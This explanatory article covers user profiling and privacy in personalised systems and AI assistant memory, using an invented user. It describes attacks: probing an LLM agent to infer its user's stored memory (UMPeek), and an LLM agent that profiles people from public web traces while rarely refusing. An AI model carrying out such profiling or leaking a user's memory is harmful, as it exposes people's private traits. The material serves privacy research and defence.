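# User profiling and privacy in personalised systems: pseudonyms, added noise and profiles people can inspect

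## What is a user profile, and how do systems use one?

A user profile is the information a computer system stores about one person and uses to adapt to that person. Researchers often call it a user model. It holds facts the person supplied, records of what the person did, and conclusions the system drew from both. A personalised system uses such a profile to change what it shows or does. Examples include an online shop that recommends books, a news app that reorders its headlines, and an AI assistant that carries details from one conversation into the next.

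Personalisation needs data about people, which creates a privacy problem. Kobsa's 2007 article *Privacy-Enhanced Personalization* describes shoppers who value an online bookshop's recommendations but wonder whether the shop will keep their purchase records confidential. The problem grows when several services share one user model, because details that one service collected for a good reason then reach the others.

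### One person, four applications

An invented person, Mara, makes this concrete. She lives in a small town and uses a news reader, an online bookshop and a health-information site. An advertiser buys space on all three. Behind them runs a user modelling server, a central service that holds one model of Mara and supplies it to all four. Programs that read from or write to a model on such a server are its client applications. After a few weeks Mara's model might contain these entries:

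| Client application | Entries in Mara's model |
|---|---|
| News reader | Follows "local politics" and "cycling"; opened 14 articles about the closure of the town's hospital; reads on a phone, mostly between 6 and 7 a.m. |
| Online bookshop | Full name and delivery address; gave five stars to a gardening memoir, three to a courtroom thriller and one to a wartime history |
| Health-information site | Searched for "numb fingers at night"; read four pages on multiple sclerosis; uses a laptop |
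| Advertiser | Clicked an advert for an ergonomic keyboard; connects from the town centre; "works at a desk" (confidence 0.8); "may change jobs soon" (confidence 0.55) |

Mara's address, the topics she follows and her star ratings are stated facts, which she typed or ticked herself. The articles she opened and the hour she read them are observed behaviour. Environment data describe the setting in which she uses a service, such as her device, her network connection and her rough location. The advertiser's last two entries are inferences. For example, a program calculated from a click on an advert that Mara works at a desk.

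Commercial software already combined all of this by 2001. Kobsa's review from that year, *Generic User Modeling Systems*, describes a product called Personalization Server, whose rules grouped visitors by their age and gender, their use of the site, and their software, hardware and network.

All these data can mislead. Stated facts can be wrong because, as Rich (1983) noted in *Users are individuals*, psychological research shows that people are unreliable sources about themselves. Rich added that people dislike answering long lists of questions before they can start. A system can record behaviour without asking questions, but the person operating it may not be the person its decisions concern. Sparck Jones (1989), in *Realism about user modelling*, called the first the "agent" and the second the "patient". A nurse who types in someone else's symptoms is only the agent. Similarly, Mara may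 have read those four pages on multiple sclerosis for her brother, and the log would not show it.

Sparck Jones also held that data about a person forms a model only if the items connect with one another, or with general knowledge in the system, in a way that supports predictions. For example, a click on a keyboard advert becomes part of a model of Mara only once a rule links such clicks to desk work, and desk work to other things she might buy.

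### The cycle of collecting, inferring and adapting

A personalised system runs in a loop. On Monday Mara opens an article about the hospital closure, and the news reader sends the server the article's subject and the time she spent on it. The server raises her score for "local health services" from, say, 0.4 to 0.6. On Tuesday the news reader fetches the new score and puts another hospital story at the top of her screen. She opens that one too, and the score rises again.

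Mara's second click was partly due to what the system put at the top, and the log doesn't show how much was due to her own interest. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues ran into this problem when they planned how to compare prediction methods for GroupLens, an early recommender for the Usenet discussion boards. In *GroupLens* (1994), they noted that people who follow a system's predictions rate only the articles those predictions led them to, which biases any later comparison. They therefore asked the participants in their next trial to read and rate every article in a training set. They also noted that a few early bad ratings could stop readers from opening an article they would have liked.

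A profiling loop can include a step for finding mistakes, though most commercial systems simply wait for the user's next click. Rich's program Grundy, which recommended novels, asked whether the user had read the book it suggested. If she had read it and disliked it, Grundy asked her a few direct questions to find which entry in its model of her had led to the bad choice, then changed that entry.

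### Four forms of user model

The simplest user profile is a list of attributes with values. Grundy's lists were unusually detailed. A new user typed a few words of self-description, and certain words triggered stereotypes, predefined sets of traits that Rich assumed occur together. One sample model that Rich printed recorded the user's politics as "liberal", with a confidence of 910 out of 1,000, and listed the stereotypes FEMINIST and INTELLECTUAL as the reasons. It also recorded a low tolerance for violence, based only on the stereotype WOMAN, which Grundy had deduced from her first name.

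Users called 72% of Grundy's suggestions good when the program used their models, against 47% when it picked books at random. Rich had written the stereotypes from intuition, but Grundy adjusted them as people used it. Its male users were all university staff and graduate students, so the stereotype MAN shifted from fast plots and thrills to philosophy.

Collaborative filtering needs no such traits. It recommends items by comparing one person's ratings or choices with those of many others, and Mara's model in such a system is just a row of numbers with gaps. GroupLens was the first system to automate the method, on the principle that people who agreed before will probably agree again. Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan (2011), in *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, give the standard formula for the predicted rating *p* of item *i* by user *u*:

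p(u, i) = r̄(u) + ( Σ s(u, v) × (r(v, i) − r̄(v)) ) ÷ ( Σ |s(u, v)| )

The sums run over other users *v* who have rated the item. Here r̄(u) is the average of all user *u*'s ratings, r(v, i) is *v*'s rating of the item, and s(u, v) is the similarity between the two users, usually a correlation between −1 (opposite tastes) and 1 (matching tastes). Subtracting each person's average corrects for people who give high marks to everything.

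Suppose that the bookshop wants to predict what Mara will think of a new novel, and that two other customers have rated it:

| Book | Mara | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening memoir | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Courtroom thriller | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Wartime history | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| New novel | ? | 5 | 2 |

All three people have an average of 3. Measured from that average, Mara's ratings of the first three books are +2, 0 and −2, and Reader A's are +1, −1 and −2. Multiplying the pairs and adding the products gives 2 + 0 + 4 = 6, and dividing by the product of the two rows' lengths, √8 × √6, gives a similarity of 0.87. The same steps for Reader B give −6 ÷ (√8 × √5), or −0.95. Reader A rated the novel 2 points above average and Reader B rated it 1 point below, so Mara's predicted rating is 3 + (0.87 × 2 + (−0.95) × (−1)) ÷ (0.87 + 0.95), or about 4.5 stars. Reader B's low rating raises the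 prediction because Reader B's ratings tend to be the opposite of Mara's.

Three books are far too few for a real system. Ekstrand and colleagues report that predictions improved when systems scaled down the similarity of any two people with fewer than 50 rated items in common. For privacy, it matters that the formula doesn't use Mara's name, age or address. It works as long as the shop can tell that the same person gave all the ratings in the row.

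A third form compresses the row into a learned vector, a short list of numbers. Ekstrand and colleagues explain it as a set of hidden topics. Each person gets a number for their interest in each topic, and each item gets a number for its relevance to that topic. The system multiplies the two numbers for each topic and adds the results to predict the person's preference. If Mara's vector is (1.2, −0.5) and the new novel's is (1.0, −0.4), the sum is 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so the system predicts that she will rate the novel 1.4 points above her average. To find the vectors, a program predicts a rating it already has, measures the error, shifts both vectors slightly to reduce it, and repeats this across all the known ratings. The resulting topics have no names, so an engineer cannot tell what Mara's −0.5 describes about her.

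The newest form of user profile is the assistant memory, ordinary text that an AI assistant stores about a user and reuses in later conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, which it attributes to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The memory is a set of short statements such as "the user is vegetarian", and the software gives the language model the whole set at the start of each new conversation, together with the user's question. The assistant decides most of what goes in. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which examined 2,050 memory entries from conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to research, explains that ChatGPT writes an entry when it judges a detail useful for future conversations.

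Because every statement in the profile is included in every conversation, details turn up where they do not belong. For example, Mara might ask for help with a cover letter and get a draft that mentions her numb fingers. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 language models memories from several areas of a person's life, then asked a question to which some of those memories were irrelevant. For the median model, an irrelevant memory distorted the answer in 53% of the test cases. The researchers had searched for scenarios that made models fail, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

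### From Grundy to assistants with memory

Grundy, which dates from 1979, built user models only for its own use. For years afterwards, each adaptive program had its own code for modelling users. Kobsa's 2001 review describes how developers gradually separated that code from the programs. In 1986 Tim Finin published GUMS, a general component that could receive facts about a user from any program and return its current assumptions about that user, though no application ever used it. Several research groups built similar tools in the early 1990s, but few were used outside the laboratories that built them.

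By the time of Kobsa's review, the growth of online commerce had led vendors to advertise around 50 tools for personalising websites, and most of the leading ones ran on a server shared by several applications. This was attractive because one application could use what another had learned about a customer, and a company could add its purchase records and marketing data to the same store. A single store is also easier to protect with encryption and access control. But Kobsa observed that the commercial servers often adapted the site directly from a pattern of clicks, without recording any interest or goal that might explain the clicks, so their models were harder to reuse for other purposes.

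Assistant memory has brought back statements that a person can read, which makes it closer to Grundy's list of traits than to a vector. It has also become portable. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. Google's demonstration shows a pasted block of text titled "User Onboarding Memory Log", which Gaertner points out was assembled by software from passing remarks over months of chats. In June, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI was giving ChatGPT a new memory system, called Dreaming, that revises its entries over time. Dreaming builds a profile without any request from the user. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) found that the profile includes things the user never typed and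 that OpenAI does not show users all of it.

### Identified, pseudonymous and anonymous data

Identified data carry a name or something equally direct. The bookshop's record of Mara is identified, since the shop has to post her parcels.

A pseudonym is a lasting identifier that links a person's sessions without naming the person. The health-information site might identify Mara only as visitor 58213, a number that it stored in her browser. When she returns, the site can recognise her as the visitor who read about multiple sclerosis and offer her the next page. From the start, GroupLens users chose pseudonyms for their ratings. Resnick and colleagues explained that other people could then see that two ratings came from one person without learning who that person was. The formula above shows why the predictions were just as good as with real names.

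Anonymous data lack even that link. If the health site keeps only a count of the people who read the page on multiple sclerosis this week, Mara is included in the total, but no record leads back to her. Personalisation is also impossible, because the cycle depends on the system connecting a second visit to the first.

Pseudonymous data differs from anonymous data in its linkability, the ability to tell that two records belong to the same person. A shared model can undo a pseudonym by linking records. Once Mara's server links visitor 58213 to the bookshop customer with a name and address, her reading on the health site becomes identified data, although that site never asked who she was. Even without such a link, a record with no name can contain enough detail to identify one person.

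### Who might misuse a profile

In his 2007 article, Kobsa lists the threats that users of personalised systems perceive, including unsolicited marketing, price discrimination, account break-ins, court subpoenas and government surveillance. The operator of Mara's server could use her model for purposes she never agreed to, such as charging her more for a book she is almost certain to want. Another application could harm her with entries it did not collect. For example, the advertiser might read the health site's records and place adverts for multiple sclerosis drugs beside her morning news. An outside attacker who broke into the server would get all four services' records at once. Someone who shares Mara's account or laptop needs no technical skill, since her partner can open the bookshop and see recommendations about living with chronic illness. The state can demand the records through a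 court or collect them by surveillance.

Designers have three main responses. They can personalise under a pseudonym, so that the model carries no name. They can perturb the data by deliberately altering them, for example with random noise, so that nobody can rely on any single value. Or they can make the model scrutable, so that Mara can read it, trace each entry to its evidence and correct mistakes. These responses protect against different people and can work against each other. A pseudonym does not protect Mara from the partner at the laptop. If a page shows her whole profile so that she can correct it, the partner can read it too.

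## What can a profile reveal beyond what a person told the system?

A profile can reveal traits that a person never mentioned, because people who share a trait often behave alike. Attribute inference means deducing such a trait from data about the person. The advertiser's guess that Mara "works at a desk" is a small example, and the same method can estimate her age, her politics or whether she has diabetes. Outsiders can also work out part of a profile's contents without opening it, by watching the recommendations it produces or the choices an AI agent makes with it.

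### Learning a trait from other people's answers

Suppose the bookshop has grown into a general store and wants to know which customers have diabetes. It starts with customers who have told it whether they do, perhaps in a survey. A program makes a row for each of them, with a 1 for every type of product the customer has bought and a 0 for every other type, and puts the survey answer beside it. The program then searches for weights, one per product type, that best reproduce the answers. Products that people with diabetes buy unusually often get positive weights. The shop tests the weights on surveyed customers it left out of the search. Mara skipped the survey, but the shop can still give her a score by applying the weights, which came from other people's answers, to her row.

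Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, predicted personal traits from Facebook Likes. Over 58,000 volunteers supplied their Likes, demographic details and the results of several psychometric tests. The researchers compressed each person's Likes into a shorter list of numbers, then used regression to predict each trait from that list. Their model distinguished gay men from heterosexual men in 88% of cases, African Americans from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. For the personality trait "openness", the prediction was almost as accurate as having the person retake the test.

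The 88% is an AUC ("area under the curve") written as a percentage, not the share of men the model would classify correctly. If one person with the trait and one without it are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the model gives the higher score to the person who has it. Blind guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Ranking two people when one of them certainly has the trait is easier than deciding whether a single person has it, especially when the trait is rare.

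### What shopping gives away

Likes are at least partly a public statement of taste, whereas people buy products such as deodorant because they need them. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) studied 4,248 US customers who had donated their purchase records and answered a survey. The records covered about 1.8 million purchases in 1,619 product categories. For each trait, the researchers trained a separate model on 80% of the customers and tested it on the other 20%. The models used only whether a customer had ever bought from a category, not how often.

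The survey asked about diabetes, smoking and drug use in the whole household, and among anyone who shared the Amazon account. Someone whose partner has diabetes therefore counted as a "yes". To see how much this mattered, the researchers also scored the models on customers who lived alone and did not share their account:

| Trait | AUC, all customers | AUC, living alone with an unshared account |
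|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.912 | 0.968 |
| Aged 55 or over | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Black | 0.806 | 0.785 |
| Regular cigarette use | 0.728 | 0.766 |
| Regular marijuana use | 0.634 | 0.589 |
| Diabetes | 0.612 | 0.819 |

The paper's abstract gives the diabetes result as "over 0.8", but that holds only for people living alone. The score is also uncertain. Only 61 of these customers reported diabetes, and the test used about a fifth of the sample, so the score is probably based on about a dozen people with the condition.

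Even if the model's true AUC were 0.82, it would produce many false alarms. Suppose the shop sets its cut-off so that the model flags three quarters of the people with diabetes and a quarter of those without, which is roughly what that score allows. Among the customers living alone, 61 reported diabetes and 835 did not. The model would flag 46 of the first group and 209 of the second, so about four in five of the people flagged would not have diabetes. An advertiser may not mind these errors, since an unwanted advert costs little, but customers would mind a great deal if an insurer used the list.

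Berke and colleagues also fitted a simpler model to find out which purchases revealed personal traits. Buying a sharps container, a box for used needles, multiplied the estimated odds of diabetes by more than seven, and buying rolling papers multiplied the estimated odds of marijuana use by more than thirty. Few purchases were such strong clues to age, sex or race, so the model added up many weak ones. Some were surprising, such as buying pickles, which raised the estimated odds that a customer was white. Even if Mara avoided buying rolling papers online, she could hardly avoid every purchase that hints at her age.

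More kinds of data made the predictions better. A random 15% of the product categories was enough to predict sex with an AUC above 0.8. For diabetes, race and the oldest age group, the scores were still rising when the researchers had used every category, so a company with a wider view of its customers would probably do better. Some traits are harder to predict. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates with a correlation of at most 0.43. The predictions therefore accounted for at most about 18% of the variation in income, so many individual guesses must have been far off.

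### Reading purchases from public recommendations

Many shops publish lists of the form "customers who bought this item also bought". *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that changes in these lists can expose one person's purchases, even though the lists name no customers and combine the choices of thousands.

The attacker starts with a few items that the target is known to own. Suppose Mara has publicly reviewed a gardening memoir, a history of canals and a guide to repairing old bicycles. The attacker checks the lists of related books for these three titles every day. One week, a book about living with multiple sclerosis rises on all three lists. Few people own all three books, so Mara most likely bought the new one. The attack works better with obscure books, because a single sale can move an item on the list of a rarely bought book, but its effect would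 be hidden by thousands of other sales on a bestseller's list.

The attacker can choose between many doubtful inferences and a few reliable ones. On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, the attack produced 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 per user at 90%. The researchers also fed real people's Netflix rating histories into their own copy of a typical recommender, where the attack recovered 4.5% of fairly active users' choices at 90% accuracy. Another test used simulated users of Hunch, a recommendation site that published statistics on its members' answers to personal questions. The attack found the right answer 74% of the time, against 34% for a method that guessed from similar people's answers. The attack did better because it detects a choice the person has actually made.

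A recommender that compares people directly, as in the worked example with Reader A and Reader B, allows a cruder attack. Someone who knows eight of Mara's books creates a group of fake accounts, each with exactly those eight. When the system looks for the customers most similar to a fake account, it finds the other fakes and Mara. Any ninth book it recommends to the fakes must come from her. Calandrino and colleagues calculated that about eight known items are enough for this to work on an average user in a dataset of hundreds of thousands.

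### Reading a profile from an agent's choices

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as arranging a dinner, and often deals with other people to do so. Its choices depend on what it remembers about the user. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, built an attack called UMPeek that uses those choices to infer what the agent remembers. The attacker is someone the agent is supposed to talk to, such as a colleague or a service provider, and sends only ordinary requests.

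Suppose an event organiser asks Mara's agent to suggest a restaurant and says nothing about diet. The agent suggests vegetarian places. UMPeek records the hypothesis that Mara is vegetarian, along with the choice that prompted it. It repeats the request to see whether the pattern holds, then tries a different task, such as a catering order, again without mentioning diet. A vegetarian order would support the hypothesis, while an order for roast beef would lead UMPeek to drop it. UMPeek ignores any detail that the request itself settled, because if the organiser had asked for beef, a beef order would reveal nothing about Mara.

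Li and colleagues compared their attack, UMPeek, with seven earlier methods on four sets of test tasks and three memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up requests. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of an attack's claims that are correct with the share of the hidden facts it finds. A perfect attack scores 1. UMPeek scored 0.619 and the best earlier method 0.100. The choice of follow-up questions mattered most. On a smaller set of the same tasks, UMPeek scored 0.651, but a version that asked a similar number of questions from a fixed list scored 0.281.

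The researchers also attacked commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with a limit of three requests. UMPeek averaged 0.500, against 0.180 for the best alternative, although the margins of error overlapped on Google's service. The user histories were synthetic, and the test covered 20 facts per service that the researchers had first confirmed the service had kept. The scores therefore measure how well the attack recovers a stored fact, but not how many facts such services store about real customers.

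Two of the three tested defences check each reply before the agent sends it. Compared with no defence, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much after 16 follow-ups against one and 90% against the other, because no single reply looked revealing. The third defence compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without any memory of the user, and withholds choices that depend too heavily on that memory. It cut UMPeek's average score to 0.187, but the agent also performed worse. On multiple-choice tasks, for example, the agent scored 0.48, against 0.66 and 0.68 under the other two defences. This loss is hard to avoid, because a choice that suits Mara better than it suits other people is also evidence about Mara.

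### Memory and what people go on to say

Assistant memory also affects the conversation. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) tested whether people reveal more to an assistant that consults its memory. Most of their evidence comes from a language model playing 300 people, each with 24 attributes, such as age, income, citizenship and disability, copied from an unnamed respondent to a US census survey. Each simulated person held 80 conversations with an assistant, on the same topics whether or not the assistant could see its memory. In both conditions the software stored a summary of every conversation. After every fifth conversation, the assistant's own model tried to infer all 24 attributes from the summaries.

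Across the four models that played the assistant, the final share of correct attributes averaged 59% with memory and 53% without. The gap was between 5 and 8 points for each model, and it generally widened as the conversations went on. Early in the run, memory sometimes led to less leakage because the conversations were shorter. Part of both percentages comes from guesses that need no record of the person. For example, a model can guess that someone has health insurance because most Americans do. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) tests for this effect directly by having a model fill in an entire profile with no observations. In the memory study, the difference between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

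The extra disclosures came from a loop in which the assistant made assumptions from a profile and people's replies then added to the profile. Suppose Mara asks an assistant for lunches she can eat at her desk, and the summary records this. A month later she asks about back pain, and the assistant suggests stretches for people who sit in an office all day. She replies that this will matter less after June, when her office closes. This confirms the assistant's assumption that she works in an office and reveals that the office is closing, and the next summary records both facts.

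The figures fit this explanation. In the first message of a conversation, the simulated users stated one of their attributes about equally often with and without memory. In messages after the assistant had replied, they did so 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without. The researchers then continued some conversations while deleting every mention of certain attributes from the assistant's replies. Later disclosures of those attributes fell by about twice as much as the effect on the next message would predict, so each mention also made further mentions more likely.

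A small pilot with real people also suggests this. Eight participants each held 30 conversations with an assistant whose memory switched on and off in blocks, and the researchers told them not to state any of eight attributes. By the end, the model had correctly inferred between three and six of the eight for every participant. For all eight participants, it first inferred more attributes while memory was on than while it was off. For seven of them, the attributes it got right included at least one they could not remember stating.

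Kaneko and colleagues then compared remedies on the two assistant models with publicly available weights. A separate model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and coherence (how well they followed on from earlier conversations).

| Condition | Attributes inferred | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory, no remedy | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Instruction not to mention or assume attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
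| Anonymising the stored summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Anonymising the user's messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Blocking any message that hints at an attribute | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Only the instruction kept most of the benefit of memory. It told the assistant not to state, assume or ask to confirm a personal attribute unless the user raised it first, and a provider could add it immediately. But it only reduces leakage to the level of an assistant that cannot see its memory, where a reader of the summaries could still infer about half the attributes. When one stronger model read the records of one of the two assistants, the reduction was not statistically significant.

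### Building a profile from public traces

A stranger may be able to profile someone without the shop's records or the assistant's memory. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts with a person's name and employer and searches the public web. It reads the most promising pages, records each fact it finds, and uses those facts to write the next round of searches. It also combines facts from different pages to draw conclusions that none of the pages contains. The method doesn't need a survey of people who disclosed a trait, because the language model can draw on general knowledge of which facts and traits tend to occur together.

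The first test covered 30 computer scientists who had consented. The researchers checked every fact by hand and compared the agent with human investigators:

| Investigator | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

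Chen and colleagues report a cost of under $3 per person for the Gemini version, which was also the slowest. Academics leave an unusually large public record, so the researchers repeated the test on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent, running GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably find more.

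One volunteer's homepage linked to a social media account with posts about hobbies. Location tags placed the volunteer at cafés near work on some days and in another city at weekends, and many posts described meals at expensive restaurants. From these the agent deduced the volunteer's weekly travel, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post had revealed any of it.

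The researchers tried to stop the agent by instructing the language model to refuse privacy-invading tasks. The model almost never refused, because each step, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page, looked like routine work. Hidden text on the target's own web page, meant to confuse the agent, also failed almost every time.

### How correct and incorrect inferences do harm

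A correct inference takes away a person's choice about who knows something about them. Calandrino and colleagues point out that even one such inference matters if it reveals a medical condition or a political affiliation. An inferred trait can also affect decisions without anyone stating it. Berke and colleagues note that an advertising system trained on purchases may pick up race or sex as a hidden pattern, then show job or housing adverts to some groups and not others. US law restricts such targeting, but people who never saw an advert would not know they had missed it.

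An incorrect inference harms people when others base decisions on it. Calandrino and colleagues argue that denying a false guess is little use when someone is judging risk, as an insurer does, or is already prejudiced. Mara was reading about her brother's multiple sclerosis, but an insurer may raise her premium without asking whether she has the disease. *InferPriv* (2026), a privacy test in which a language model guesses private traits from a single outgoing message, addresses this kind of mistake by instructing the model to distinguish the writer from relatives.

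Correcting a mistake in a profile can reveal more private information. If Mara tells the health site that she does not have multiple sclerosis and was reading for her brother, the site learns about her brother. In the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, only 3% of the assistant's replies carried forward a wrong value from an earlier conversation, but users did not correct 68% of those errors. When the researchers barred users from stating their attributes, users corrected only 3% of the errors, and about half of the wrong values reappeared in the model's next set of guesses.

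Declining to answer did not protect the simulated users either. Those without health insurance refused to discuss it three times as often as those with it, 21% against 7%. After a refusal, the model's next guess shifted towards "not insured". Its guesses became more accurate for users without insurance (from 27% to 41%) and less accurate for users with it (from 90% to 71%). The same happened with citizenship, disability, unemployment and low income. A language model decided when these users refused, so real people may refuse at other moments and for other reasons.

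## Who gets to see a profile that several systems share?

Any application allowed to read an entry in a shared profile can use the entry and pass it on. Who sees the profile therefore depends partly on the rules the server enforces and partly on what each application does with the entries it reads.

Companies share user models because each application gains from what the others learned. When Mara first opens the bookshop, it has no ratings from her and can recommend only bestsellers. If it can read the news reader's entries, it can show her books about cycling on that first visit. Mara also states a preference once instead of four times. But sharing spreads mistakes too. If the advertiser wrongly guesses that she "may change jobs soon", the bookshop could recommend interview guides.

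### Five relationships between two applications

Kobsa and Schreck (2003), in *Privacy through Pseudonymity in User-Adaptive Systems*, designed a user modelling server that protects the people it describes. Each application has a view of a user, which is the set of entries it can see, and they distinguished five relationships between two applications' views of the same user.

| Relationship | Meaning | Example from Mara's services |
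|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Each application has its own model, and nothing connects the two | The health site keeps a model of visitor 58213, and the bookshop keeps one of a named customer |
| Separate entries | Both use one model but see no entry in common | On the shared server, the bookshop sees only star ratings and the health site sees only searches |
| Identical | Both see the same entries | The news reader and the advertiser both see every topic, article and reading time |
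| Included | One application sees everything the other sees, and more | The advertiser sees Mara's topics, while the news reader sees the topics and the articles behind them |
| Overlapping | They share some entries, and each has others of its own | The news reader and the health site share the score for "local health services" but not articles or searches |

Each of the two applications can read the same data whether Mara has two separate models or one record with separate entries. But if there is one record, the operator, a court or an intruder can get both sets of entries at once, and a program on the server can draw inferences from them together.

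Four applications form six pairs, and each pair can have a different relationship. Information can also travel along a chain of overlapping views. Suppose the news reader shares the "local health services" score with the health site and the list of Mara's topics with the advertiser. A visit to the health site raises the score. The news reader then shows Mara more health stories, she opens them, and "health" is added to her topics. The advertiser now has information that came from the health site, although the two share no entry.

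### Information that leaves the setting where a person gave it

Mara expects the health site to know which pages it sent her, so that record does her no harm until it reaches the advertiser. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy on this difference. She argued that every social setting, such as a clinic, a workplace or a friendship, has norms about which information belongs there and where it may go next. Contextual integrity means that information moves according to those norms.

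Later versions of the theory describe a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and "transmission principle", the condition under which the information is shared (for example, in confidence or for payment). When Mara looks up numb fingers, she is both subject and sender, the health site is the recipient, and the condition is that the site uses her search to find helpful pages. If the server gives the same entry to the advertiser, the subject and type stay the same, but the sender, recipient and condition change.

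This is why marking entries "public" or "private" doesn't help much. Mara's bookshop, postman and neighbours all know her address, but she would be alarmed to find it beside a record of her symptoms. Her symptoms are sensitive, yet her doctor can share them with a specialist without wronging her.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is harder to apply to new technology, which has no settled norms. For example, people haven't agreed what an assistant that reads someone's email may tell that person's colleagues. Nissenbaum compares the new flow of information with the practice it replaces and presumes that a departure from established norms is a violation. She drops that presumption if the new flow serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. People will often disagree about whether it does, and software can't settle that by looking up a rule.

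Software can check a rule once people have written it down. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses such norms in formal logic, including parts of the US laws on health records, bank customers and children's data. Some of its norms allow a flow of information if a condition holds, and others forbid it unless a condition holds. To apply norms like these, Mara's server would have to record who supplied each entry and under what condition, which a plain list of attributes and values does not do.

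### Purpose limitation

Designers can turn much of this into one rule, purpose limitation, under which data gathered for one purpose should not be used for another. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, included the rule in its 1980 privacy guidelines.

Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002) showed in *Hippocratic Databases* how a database could enforce the rule, using an online bookseller as their main example. The bookseller needs a customer's address to deliver parcels and their purchase history to recommend books. For each kind of data, the database stores its purpose, the outside parties who may receive it and how long the company may keep it. Every query must state its purpose, so a query for "delivery" returns Mara's address and one for "advertising" returns nothing.

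The rule is hard to apply to user modelling servers because, as Kobsa and Schreck observed, these servers collect as much data as possible and keep it for uses nobody has thought of yet. An operator can also choose a purpose so broad, such as "improving your experience", that it covers any use. The database cannot check whether an application has stated its purpose truthfully.

### Four access-control models that fit badly

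Access control determines which programs may read or change which data. Kobsa and Schreck considered four established models before choosing a fifth. Most of the four were designed for armies, governments and financial firms, and none suits a profile that many applications read and update all day.

Brewer and Nash published the **Chinese Wall** model in 1989 to prevent conflicts of interest among consultants. A consultant may advise any bank, but after reading one bank's files may not open a competitor's. On Mara's server, the operator could declare that health entries conflict with employment entries, so that no application learns both. The order of requests, rather than Mara's wishes, would then decide who sees what. If the advertiser read "may change jobs soon" first, it would lose access to the health entries, which it could have kept by asking for them first. The model also stops anyone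 who has read two organisations' files from writing to either, in case they copy secrets across. Personalised applications constantly read one another's entries and write new ones, so most would soon be unable to update the profile.

**Noninterference.** Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined this condition in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Take the full history *h* of what all the applications did, delete every action by the health site, and replay the rest. The health site does not interfere with the advertiser if the advertiser sees the same results both times:

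out(advertiser, h) = out(advertiser, purge(h))

Here purge(h) is the history without the health site's actions. The condition covers inferences as well as direct reading. If the server infers "interested in neurology" from Mara's searches and shows it to the advertiser, the two results differ and the test fails. But applications share a model so that what one observes can change what another does, and requiring noninterference between every pair would remove the reason to share it.

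Bell and LaPadula developed the classic version of multilevel security in 1973 for the US military. Every program and every piece of data has a level. A program may read data at or below its own level and write data at or above it, so secrets never move down. Suppose the health site is at the top level and the advertiser at the bottom. When the health site asks Mara whether stress might explain her symptoms, she replies that she is happy in her job and has no plans to leave. The site can read the advertiser's entry "may change jobs soon" and now has evidence that it is wrong, but it cannot correct the entry, because writing to a lower level might carry health information to the advertiser. The advertiser may add entries at the top level, though it cannot read what is there.

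Biba's model of 1977 protects accuracy by reversing both rules. The health site can correct the advertiser's entries, but the advertiser can't change the health site's. The health site can no longer read the advertiser's entries, because bad data could mislead it. If an operator applies both models with the same levels, each application can read and change only the entries at its own level.

**Information flow.** In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) attached labels to data and gave each result the combined labels of its inputs. If the server uses a health search and a keyboard advert to estimate that Mara has a strain injury, the estimate carries the labels "health" and "advertising", and only an application cleared for both may read it. This model handles inference better than the others, but a vector learned from all four services carries all four labels, so hardly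 any application may read it unless someone removes some of them. Mara's server also cannot enforce the labels once the news reader copies a score to its own computers.

### Roles and a reference monitor

Kobsa and Schreck chose role-based access control, in which an administrator gives permissions to roles and then assigns the roles to applications. A consumer reads entries, a producer adds them, and a maintainer changes or deletes them. Each role exists at three levels of trust, which makes nine combinations. Suppose the levels are low, medium and high, and each includes the ones below it. Mara's server might then use these settings:

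| Application | Consumer | Producer | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health site | High | High | High |
| Bookshop | Medium | Medium | Low |
| News reader | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Advertiser | Low | Low | None |

Her symptom searches are high-trust entries, her star ratings and the "local health services" score are medium-trust, and her list of topics and the advertiser's guesses are low-trust. The health site can now correct "may change jobs soon" because a maintainer at the high level can also change low-trust entries.

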